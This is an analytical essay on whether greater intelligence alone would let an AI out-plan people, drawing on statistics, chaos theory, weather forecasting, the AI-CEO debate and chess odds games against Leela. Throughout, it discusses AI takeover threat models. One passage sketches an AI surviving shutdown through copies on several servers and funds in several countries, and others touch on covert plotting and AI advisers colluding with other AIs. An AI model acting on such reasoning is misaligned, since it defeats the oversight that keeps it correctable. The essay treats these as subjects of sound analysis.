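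Thinking can still help in two ways. One is by revealing what a hypothesis predicts. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) a century. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory gave the right figure. The evidence had been on record for over fifty years, but nobody could tell what it was evidence for until there was a better theory. This kind of case best supports the strong version, and there may be many more like it in the scientific literature. It still required telescopes and a long series of observations.

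Thinking can also improve the prior odds. A commenter on titotal's post argued that everyday observations of gravity favour neither Newton's theory nor general relativity, so only the priors can rank them. The commenter added that general relativity might look just as simple as Newton's theory to a mind as familiar with curved geometry as we are with flat. titotal partly agreed, allowing that relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew the physics Einstein knew, but not for an AI that had seen three pictures. A reader of Understanding AI's review made the related point that Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which is very strange on reflection.

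Physicists have previously had to choose between theories when an experiment could not show which was right. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the substance then thought to carry light, and found none. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz explained the result by proposing that objects shrink in the direction of their motion through the ether, which would hide the effect. Einstein's special theory of relativity also fitted the result, without an ether. Most physicists eventually preferred relativity, which didn't need an undetectable substance.

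A preference for simplicity has served physics well because its basic laws are short, but it is much less useful for predicting which of two ministers will resign first. Another reader pointed out that even in the apple example, the laws are only a small part of what the AI has to guess. It must also work out that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, which together take much longer to describe than the law of gravity. An AI looking for the shortest overall explanation might accept the wrong laws if that made the rest simpler.

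### Telling 50% from 55%

Plans against the world would mostly depend on more ordinary facts than relativity, such as which of two messages persuades more people. Take the AI from the election example. Its old message wins over 50% of the voters who see it and its new one 55%, but the AI doesn't know this and has to find out by showing each message to a separate group. The usual formula for the size of each group is:

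n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05²

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The middle terms measure how much voters vary, and the denominator is the square of the difference. The AI needs about 1,560 voters per group, or 3,120 in all. If the difference were half as big, it would need four times as many.

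With only 100 voters in each group, the worse message would come out ahead more than a fifth of the time, and the AI could not tell from those 200 answers when this had happened.

A better mind could cut the number considerably. If records of past campaigns already show that the old message persuades 50% of voters, the AI needs to test only the new one, on about 780 people. It could also check the result after every voter and stop once the answer is clear enough. With roughly the same error rates, this would take about 490 voters on average if the new message really persuades 55%, and about 290 if it is no better than the old one. The AI could do even better by writing a more persuasive message. If that message persuaded 70% of voters, about 90 people per group would be enough to show its advantage.

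Good background knowledge also reduces the evidence needed. Suppose the AI wants odds of 19 to 1 that the message will work before it commits. If it starts from even odds, it needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if the message works as if it doesn't. If its understanding of voters justifies starting at 9 to 1, the evidence only needs to be about twice as likely. But the AI must have got that understanding from somewhere, and if it starts out confident and wrong, it will need more evidence to correct its view than if it had started from even odds.

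No matter how clever the design, some voters have to see the message and respond. Testing many messages at once also produces false positives. If the AI tests 1,000 new messages that are all exactly as good as the old one, about 25 will look significantly better by chance. It can retest those 25, but at 1,560 voters per message, the first round already uses more than 1.5 million people.

A big online advertiser can reach that many people quickly, so the sample size is no great obstacle to the weak version of the sufficiency claim when the plan consists of advertisements. It is a serious obstacle when the plan is a coup, because a planner cannot try 1,560 coups to learn which kind works. Many laboratory experiments fall in between, since they can be repeated but each takes time. Data are easiest to get in games. *Limits to Learning*, an essay arguing that data limit every kind of intelligence,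 points out that the program AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience at Go within days because it could produce practically unlimited data by playing itself.

### A child raised by Aristotle

Dean Ball's *2023*, an essay from 2026, argues against the strong version with a thought experiment. Ball imagines a baby certain to grow up with an IQ of 300, 500, or 1,000, but raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece. He doubts that this person would invent all of modern science within a few years or decades. Ball says that Aristotle was surely more intelligent than he himself is, but that he would still beat Aristotle in a biology or physics exam.

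Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, so a more intelligent mind finds better patterns or needs fewer examples. He expects machines to overtake us within the next decade. But he argues that a mind also needs the right data, and that most of what is interesting about the universe can't be worked out from first principles.

He is probably right about the child, although the child might get further than he suggests. Most mathematics needs no data. Galileo studied falling bodies by rolling balls down a ramp and timing them with a water clock, and the Greeks could have made both. So for some 1,900 years after Aristotle, people had the equipment for an experiment that would have corrected his account of falling, but they lacked the idea or a reason to try it. A brilliant child might have done it by the age of twelve. But the same child couldn't have discovered bacteria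 without a microscope, or the anomaly in Mercury's orbit without decades of observations through good telescopes. An IQ of 1,000 would help in designing a microscope, but somebody would still have to learn to make the lenses.

*Limits to Learning* credits Einstein mainly with being the first to combine Galileo's principle of relativity, Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, Riemann's geometry and the Michelson–Morley result. This seems unfair, since thousands of other physicists had inherited the same work. But the essay also contains a good question: would you rather have your IQ raised to 200, or have immediate access to every research paper from the next fifty years? For most practical purposes the papers look like the better choice, because they would report what happened when people tried things.

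### What the written record leaves out

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, the reply to Ball, accepts his conclusion about the child but argues that an AI would not be in the child's position, because it starts with much of what humanity has written down. The essay adds that this record probably contains the pieces of many discoveries that nobody has made yet because the pieces are in different fields. Darwin arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population, and Larry Page created Google's PageRank after seeing that web links work like academic citations. An AI could search for such connections systematically, across more writing than any person could read.

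This is the strongest answer to Ball, and it makes the falling apple largely irrelevant. A superintelligence would not have to discover gravity from a webcam, because it would have read Newton and Einstein. It might be able to check some of the connections it found immediately against published data, but others would only be promising guesses. One of the essay's examples is the family of weight-loss drugs that includes Ozempic, which goes back to a researcher studying the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, as a treatment for diabetes. The weight loss was "a complete surprise", in the essay's words, and nobody had deduced it by connecting existing papers.

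Researchers have begun to ask what a model could discover from an old record. Simon Willison's weblog discusses Talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. Its makers' report repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself. We would learn more about the model than about the record from a success, since Einstein has already shown that someone could get there with roughly what physicists knew in 1911. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that today's generative AI would fail because it has no mechanism for leaping from experience to new explanations. Even if he is right, a later system might have one, but it could still use only what the record contains.

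Some skills are missing from the record because nobody has written them down. Ball's example is the chipmaker TSMC. Some of its knowledge is secret by law, but some isn't held by any single employee because it exists only in how the whole company works together. Spies can photograph documents, as TSMC's engineers did, but photographs don't show what an experienced team does when a machine starts behaving oddly. An AI could learn some of this by watching the team at work or employing its members, and the rest by running a factory, with poor results at first.

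Failures are missing too, because scientists and journals prefer to publish successes. Suppose a treatment is useless and 20 laboratories test it, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one gets a false positive is about 64%. A reader who sees one published success and assumes it was the only test will think that result is 16 times as likely if the treatment works (80%) as if it doesn't (5%). If the other laboratories would not have published their failures, the true ratio is only about 1.6. A superintelligence would know about this bias and trust the paper less, but it couldn't recover the results that the other 19 laboratories never wrote up.

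The record also contains mistakes that nobody has noticed. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it contributed a great deal. Anyone who relied on their published and unpublished work the day before the test would have inherited the error. A much better physicist might have suspected it, and would then have wanted to measure how that form of lithium reacts.

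An opponent's current intentions are the hardest thing to find in any archive. An AI can learn from a library how generals have usually behaved, but not what a particular general will decide tomorrow, especially if she hasn't decided yet. Even intercepting a message that states her intentions may not help. If she encrypts it with a random key as long as the message and uses the key only once, every possible message of that length remains as likely as it was before the AI intercepted it. This is the zero correlation that Yudkowsky mentions, and no amount of intelligence can recover the message from the encrypted text alone. The AI would have to steal the key, bribe a clerk or get somebody to talk.

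The weak version lets an AI do all of these things. *Limits to Learning* objects that an AI would also need practice at gathering information secretly, and that its early failures would be conspicuous. That would be a problem for an AI that had to start by breaking into army headquarters, but it is less of a problem where people volunteer their secrets. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* cites a 2026 survey in which 48% of employees admitted to putting sensitive company or customer information into an AI chatbot.

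## Unpredictable systems, and control without prediction

Even an AI with all the data it could buy has to forecast the effects of its actions. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that for some systems, no amount of intelligence makes a long forecast possible. They assume that the superintelligence has as much computing power and memory as it needs and is limited only by the laws of physics.

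### How small errors grow

In a chaotic system, any error in your knowledge of the system's present state grows exponentially. One of Heninger and Johnson's examples is pinball. If the ball hits a round bumper slightly to the left of where you expected, it leaves at a different angle and will be even further from its expected position at the next bumper. Suppose each bounce multiplies the error by five. An initial error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres, nearly the width of the ball, after 12 bounces. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know the ball's position and speed together, and for a steel ball that limit is a few million times smaller than an atom. Measuring that precisely would let you predict only about nine more bounces.

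The general formula for how far ahead you can forecast is:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest tolerable error, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. After time t the error is δe^(λt), and the formula gives the time at which it reaches Δ. If Δ is the error from always guessing the system's long-run average, t is the prediction horizon, the furthest ahead that a forecast beats that guess.

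Suppose errors double every day, so that λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. If your initial error is a hundredth of what you can tolerate, you can forecast 6.6 days ahead. Measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast to 10.0 days, and another tenfold improvement extends it to 13.3. Each tenfold improvement adds ln(10)/λ, or 3.3 days. To forecast a year ahead, you would need an initial error about 10^110 times smaller than the one you can tolerate.

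A superintelligence could design better instruments and better models, which would make δ smaller. But λ is a property of the system, so the AI can't reduce it by thinking. How much this limits prediction depends on the system. The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but their errors take millions of years to grow, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

Heninger and Johnson accept that an agent can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when it can't predict the details. The owner of a pinball arcade can't predict where a ball will go but knows roughly how much money the machines will take this month. In some systems even the statistics change unpredictably. A superintelligence might find patterns there that people have missed, but it could not recover most of the lost information.

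### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Under the formula, anyone who can measure precisely enough can forecast as far ahead as they like. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather is less predictable than that. Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that errors in forecasting a large storm system double about every three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still.

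Suppose a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model represent smaller motions, but errors in those motions grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again:

7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

In Lorenz's model, even infinitely small grid boxes would allow weather forecasts only two weeks ahead. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid flow impose such a limit. In the model, the limit exists only because errors grow faster at each smaller scale, and how much faster depends on how much of the wind's energy is in small eddies. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main objection to the model, which is that Lorenz emphasised a distribution of energy that doesn't fit large weather systems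 very well.

The simple formula can also be too pessimistic. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* considers systems with both small, fast motions and large, slow ones. In these systems, the formula greatly underestimates the horizon when large errors are tolerable, because errors in the fast motions stop growing while they are still small. For example, a forecaster can predict whether a storm is coming further ahead than they can predict the shape of each cloud.

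In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model that Google DeepMind trained on weather from 1979 to 2015. They ran it from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and compared the forecasts with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They then worked backwards through GraphCast to find small changes to the starting weather that would have brought each forecast closer to what happened.

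These changes cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%, so the typical error fell by roughly 60%. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of later weather. A 15-day forecast from these conditions was about as accurate as an ordinary five-day forecast, and the forecasts remained useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing what the weather turned out to be. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting conditions exist. The adjustments also had to be extremely fine. To go beyond 14 days, Vonich and Hakim had to calculate with about 16 digits instead of about seven, and no weather station measures temperature to even seven.

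It is also unclear whether the adjusted starts were closer to the real weather or only compensated for GraphCast's errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they studied 36 dates in 2017 and adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting weather. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced the error by 87%, but they warn that such a flexible method may be fitting quirks of a single ten-day period. They are now less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on forecasting.

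AI weather models may be the wrong tool for testing Lorenz's argument, because they don't usually reproduce the fast growth of tiny errors that it depends on. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no fast error growth. The version with one-hour steps showed something like that growth, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

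Vonich and Hakim answer that they compared their forecasts with a record of the real atmosphere, which does have clouds and eddies. If a model without them can follow the weather for a month, small errors may have little effect on large-scale weather. This is less convincing because they used that same month's weather to choose the forecasts' starting conditions.

Still, earlier experts were much too pessimistic about learning from weather records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from past data would require 10^30 years of records. AI models now forecast the weather using about 40 years of records, partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without tracking each one. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) train a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It performs about as well as the leading physics-based system overall,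 and better on several measures at five to six weeks. A farmer could use such a forecast to judge whether a month is likely to be dry, but not to choose a day for the harvest. A superintelligence would probably find many more questions of this kind that people don't yet realise they can answer.

### Processes with no shortcut

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody knows the present state exactly. Some processes may be hard to forecast even for someone who does. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome faster than going through all the steps. Compound interest is reducible, since one formula gives the balance after 1,000 years without calculating the 999 balances in between. Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible process is Rule 30, which starts with one black cell in a row of white ones and colours each cell in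 the next row according to the three nearest cells in the row above. Nobody has found a formula that gives the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row without working through the earlier rows, or proved that no such formula exists.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that social change, ecosystems and market reactions are all irreducible. It concludes that a superintelligence trying to steer civilization would face "the same irreducible uncertainties that limit human planners", and that its greater computing power would not remove them. Dean Ball makes a similar point about hard-to-predict systems.

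The reviewer doesn't show that markets are irreducible, and doing so would be hard. Even if they are, irreducibility only rules out shortcuts to the exact outcome. Nobody can calculate the path of every molecule in a car tyre, but a simple law gives the pressure after the tyre warms up. Given an accurate model and the starting state, a fast enough computer could also simulate every step before it happens. It would have neither for a whole society, so the obstacle is again missing data.

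Human planners have always worked under these uncertainties, yet some have built empires while others went bankrupt. A superintelligence would share our limits but could still do better than we do.

### Steering without a forecast

The most common reply to the chaos argument is that an agent can control a system without being able to forecast it. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that expert pinball players try to keep the ball where they can control it, away from the more chaotic parts of the table, without calculating its path. Another said that a sensible person would ask a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things, rather than ask it to predict them.

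Frequent correction can replace a great deal of precision. Suppose an agent can set the earlier system, in which errors double every day, so that the initial error is at most 1% of what the agent can tolerate. If it then leaves the system alone, it can lose control in less than a week. If it resets the system every day with the same precision, it can keep the error within 2% of what it can tolerate for years. But if it learns the system's state only once a week, the error can reach 128% before it responds. The agent therefore needs to forecast only as far as its next correction, rather than the whole year, but each correction has to be strong enough to undo the drift.

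A third commenter argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer, because a tiny push grows into a large effect. This works for spacecraft. In the 1980s NASA engineers used the sensitivity of orbits near the Earth and Moon to send an ageing probe to a comet on very little fuel. But they knew its orbit very accurately and could keep correcting it.

A push can also be too small to have a lasting effect. Responding to Palmer's article in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, researchers concluded that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between air molecules would absorb such a small disturbance. Other controllers can also cancel a push, even if they aren't intelligent. If someone opens a window to cool a room, the thermostat turns up the heating without detecting that the window is open.

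Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the whole brain does. Several commenters were unimpressed, and one noted that many ordinary people are already good at manipulating others. A fraudster doesn't need to predict what a particular victim will think, because he can write to 10,000 people and concentrate on the 20 who reply. Another commenter found the argument somewhat reassuring, because if an AI had to keep intervening to maintain its influence over somebody, a retreat in the countryside would be enough to clear that person's mind.

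An agent can also choose plans that work in many possible futures. Palmer describes how forecasters run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and use them to estimate the probability of extreme weather. Aid agencies decide in advance how high the probability must be before they send food and medicine. If sending supplies early costs $1 million and saves $5 million when a flood comes, it is worth doing whenever the probability is above 20%, even if nobody knows whether the flood will happen. A superintelligence could prepare similarly by keeping money in several countries and copies of itself on several servers. If it had three independent ways of surviving a shutdown, each with a 50% chance of working, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one worked. But it would have to set up all three beforehand, and somebody might discover them.

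Some goals need less steering than others. To put a vase on a particular shelf, you have to carry it there carefully, but you can break it by dropping it. The virus in Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story would spread without further instructions, although the AI would first have to be confident that it would work. The AI would have to make far more corrections to run the world afterwards than to wreck it.

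This is a good answer to the claim that chaos makes intelligence useless. Accepting it also means giving up the strong version of the sufficiency claim in most cases, because an agent that keeps correcting its plan relies on feedback. The Reason reviewer similarly says that steering requires feedback and a means of acting, as well as prediction. The weak version still holds as long as the AI can observe and act often enough. An AI running a company's warehouses can make corrections all day without anyone minding, but an AI plotting in secret runs a small risk of exposure with each correction.

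### The AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that unpredictability removes most of an AI's advantage at long-range planning. They accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields, including programming, hacking and parts of science, but they expect "diminishing returns" to intelligence as plans get longer. A sophisticated forecaster easily beats a simple one over a few days, but over a long enough period neither does better than a rule of thumb.

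They distinguish between short-term goals, whose results people can judge on their own merits, and long-term goals, which nobody can assess with confidence until the plan has been carried out. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in this sense, while choosing a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term one. AI systems with only short-term goals could help people with nearly everything, including defence, for example by helping programmers prove mathematically that important software is secure. So a superintelligence with plans of its own would have to beat people helped by AI systems that were excellent engineers and advisers, rather than people as they are today.

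Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase market share. An AI chief executive might have a strategy that is as hard to explain as a queen sacrifice in chess that is justified only by a huge tree of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that a board would follow such a strategy blindly, or that it would work in a world as noisy as ours.

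Barak and Edelman take their evidence from human careers from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and members of parliament about 0.7, while doctors scored about 1.2. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

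The same figures also contain some evidence on the other side, since chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company. Those at companies with 10 to 24 employees scored about 0.4 standard deviations above average, and those at companies with 25 to 249 employees about 0.6. This may be because intelligence helps people run large organisations, or because large organisations prefer people with good degrees. In any case, the tests only compare people with one another, and voters and boards choose leaders for many reasons besides their ability to plan.

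Barak and Edelman also think that long-range planning is hard to train. If an AI learns from a reward at the end of a task and every step has a 1% chance of ruining the task, it will complete 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, but nobody can do that with an election. Developers can partly avoid these problems by rewarding intermediate steps or by training on many shorter tasks. They have also used reward-based training much more since 2022, when Barak and Edelman wrote that it had had little success outside games.

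One reader replied that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. This is logically fair, but the AI also has to recognise the plan before trying it. Another reader doubted their division of jobs. Mathematicians can follow a research programme for decades, as Richard Hamilton did with the ideas that Grigori Perelman later turned into a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, while many executives think about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

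A more serious problem is that long-term success may not require long-term foresight. An AI that makes better decisions than its rivals about the coming week, and reassesses every week, could be far ahead in ten years without ever having a ten-year plan. Barak and Edelman would answer that a human chief executive could get the same weekly advice from short-term AI. The remaining question is whether people could use that advice as quickly and safely as an AI could use its own.

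Speed favours the AI, because a person who reads every recommendation before approving it can approve only a limited number each day. Barak and Edelman reply in part that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. This is true of mathematical proofs and often of software. But by their own definition, nobody can check a long-term strategy with confidence until it has been tried. People would also have to trust their AI advisers not to make the kind of deal with other AIs that Yudkowsky expects.

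The history of chess also suggests that human partners may not stay useful. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped once the programs became strong enough, presumably because the people no longer contributed anything. Chess has no hidden information or noise, so people might remain useful in business for longer, though neither side can say how much longer.

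### Opponents who adapt

People, unlike the weather, change their behavior in response to forecasts. George Hotz, a programmer who blogs as geohot (2023), uses the stock market as an example. Someone might plan to download every past share price, train a huge model on them, buy the stocks it predicts will rise, and become a billionaire by the end of the week. Hedge funds already use this method, and most people who work at them aren't billionaires. To predict prices, the model has to predict the other traders and their computers, which may be predicting it in return.

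Hotz contrasts the real world with Go. The rules of Go never change, and the board is far too small to contain the computers playing on it, whereas the real world contains all the computers that are trying to predict it. He concludes that a trading model would dominate only if its owner had more computing power than the rest of the market combined.

That condition is too strong, because a trader doesn't need to simulate every rival to notice a mistake that many of them make. The Medallion fund at Renaissance Technologies made extraordinary returns for decades with a tiny share of the world's computers. But Renaissance limited the fund's size, because large trades move prices and use up the opportunity. A pattern in prices tends to disappear as more money bets on it, so a trader who correctly identifies a past pattern can still lose money betting on it.

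Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who decides by flipping a fair coin will win half the time on average, even against a superintelligence. Guards can do the same by patrolling at random times. But randomizing only protects people in contests they already have a reasonable chance of winning. A chess player who chooses moves at random, for example, is unpredictable but still loses quickly.

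Hotz allows that his argument would fail if one group controlled most of the world's computing power, or discovered a trick that made its computers 10^20 times more efficient. He considers such a trick very unlikely, since nobody has ever built a steam engine that much better than everyone else's. However, markets are unusually hard to get ahead in, because thousands of well-paid people look for the same mistakes and can respond within seconds. A government may take months to notice a new tactic and years to pass a law against it. An AI that corrected its plans every day could make a lot of progress in that time, even if it could not forecast the law.

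## Skill against a head start: chess odds and real-time strategy

In an odds game, the stronger player starts with fewer pieces or resources than the weaker one. Chess players have given odds for centuries to make games between unequal opponents interesting. The results also show how much material a lead in skill can make up for, at least in chess.

### What a rating gap predicts

The Elo formula gives the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

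E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the difference between the two ratings. If D is 200, then 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and the stronger player should score 1/1.316, or 76%. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 91%, and a gap of 800 gives 1/1.01, or 99%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten.

The formula can also estimate a rating from a score. Someone who scores 76% against opponents rated 2,000 has played at the level of a 2,200, and chess players call this figure a performance rating. To measure a handicap in rating points, you can take pieces away from the stronger player until the two players score evenly. The missing pieces are then worth the difference between their ratings.

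### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), tried this on himself. He estimated his own rating at about 1,100, and his opponent was Stockfish 14, rated about 3,549, at the highest level on the chess site Lichess. With equal pieces, the formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million.

When Stockfish played without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. When it played without its two bishops, he won two out of four. When it played without a rook, he lost about 20 games before he got a draw, then played about 30 more before he won. When it was missing only a knight, he lost every game.

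He tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, he began the queen games with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped less because it sits in a corner during the opening. By the time he could use it, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material difference.

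titotal was answering the argument that nobody can expect to beat a superior player, so the details of the fight don't matter. The same reasoning would have shown that he couldn't beat Stockfish with an extra queen. He concludes that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of intelligence, though he says that his games reveal very little about what would count as a queen in a conflict with a real AI.

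His own childhood complicates the conclusion, because his father, a strong club player, used to start without a queen and still often beat him. Extra resources are worth most to people who already know how to use them. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on chess engines. Kaufman thinks an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player near master level, perhaps 600 to a decent club player and about 50 to a typical eight-year-old, who will soon give a piece away anyway.

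### Why the choice of engine mattered

Readers of the LessWrong copy of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It looks for the move that works best against perfect replies, even when it is playing an amateur. One reader compared it to an AI that never emails its dangerous protein design to a laboratory, because it assumes the technicians are as clever as it is and will see what the design does.

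Suppose an engine that is a queen down can either play a solid move and lose slowly or set a trap that loses at once if the opponent sees it. Stockfish judges each move by the opponent's best reply, so it plays the solid move, which might win 2% of games against an amateur. If the amateur misses the trap 30% of the time and loses half of those games, the trap wins 15% of games.

Strong human players know this. According to one reader, the grandmaster Aman Hambleton reached a rating of 2,100 on Chess.com while giving up his queen for a pawn at the start of every game. He kept the position complicated, refused exchanges and let his opponents run short of time. Hambleton is far weaker than Stockfish, but he was playing to beat his particular opponents.

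Leela Chess Zero, a free engine built on the same method as DeepMind's AlphaZero, now has versions made for odds games. Its ordinary neural networks played these games badly. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that a network without its bishops seemed to play as if they were still on the board. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes how the developers retrained the network on games in which it started without a knight and faced an engine that imitated strong human players.

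They also changed how the engine searches through possible moves. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured the problem with the standard search by having an engine that used it play without a queen against a fixed opponent. The engine won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% at 800, but only 25% at 20,000. Longer searches relied more heavily on the assumption that the opponent would reply perfectly, and the engine's play became more like that of an ordinary engine.

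Joshi's search examines the opponent's options a set number of times, then stops updating its estimate of how likely each reply is. The estimate still includes mistakes a weaker player might make, while the search looks deeper for its own best moves. With this search, the win rate rose at each step, from 37% to 58% to 82%. Joshi reports that the change added about 150 rating points against people online.

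So the standard engine played worse with more computing time because its model of its opponent was wrong. This counts against the strong version of the sufficiency claim if an AI can learn how people make mistakes only by watching them. Leela's developers used an imitation of human play, which depends on records of human games. But the main developer of KataGo, a Go program, explained in a comment on titotal's post that it trains against a copy of itself given as little as an eighth of the computation. The stronger side learns, without any human games, to prefer positions in which a more limited player is likely to err.

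Odds play also involves more than setting traps. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that the side that is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because trailing 9 to 8 is better than trailing 5 to 4. An AI could work that out by arithmetic.

### Leela against the grandmasters

In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara played ten fast games against an ordinary Leela network that started without a knight. He won six and lost two. That December, the retrained network played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), all six losses came in the ten games in which each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move. In the other four games, Liang won once and drew three times.

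Four games are too few to show that more time would have kept him from losing. Marcogio9 reports an unofficial match between Leela and another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, with fifteen minutes each plus ten seconds a move. Leela again started without a knight and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2.

In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost a blitz match to Leela by 14 to 2 when it played without a knight. When it played without a rook, he lost by 9.5 to 4.5, although he had the first move in eight of the fourteen games. Kaufman writes that Nakamura had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference. Nakamura drew a match at an even faster speed when Leela played without a queen.

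The best test of slow play took place in Jerusalem in November 2025, with prize money for wins and draws. Each human player had ninety minutes plus thirty seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in 31 games Leela started without a rook, it won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its opponents were strong players with an average rating of 2,166, though none was a grandmaster. Leela's 71% score against them gives it a performance rating of 2,321 under the Elo formula.

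Players who started with an extra rook still had little room for error against Leela. Lichess grades the accuracy of each player's moves by comparing them with Stockfish's choices, and no one who scored below 97% beat Leela. Some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Leela usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against Leela, with the engine playing without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that at three minutes a game, the engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of them against international masters, who are one title below grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong,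 whose blitz rating is above 2,700, won 20 to 14.

### What time is worth

In Kaufman's forum discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the programmer Christopher Whittington objected to these blitz games. He thinks people make so many oversights at such speeds that the results prove nothing, and he wanted games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replied that slow games are hard to organise, make cheating harder to detect, and would lower Leela's performance by several hundred points.

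The rook games support his estimate. In blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost nine, for a performance rating of 2,909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. A person with an extra rook is therefore a much harder opponent with plenty of time than in a hurry. In a conflict with an AI, the time people had would depend on how early they noticed the conflict and how fast events moved. A government with a month to respond is closer to the players in Jerusalem, while an engineer with two minutes to decide whether to shut down a data centre is closer to Nakamura.

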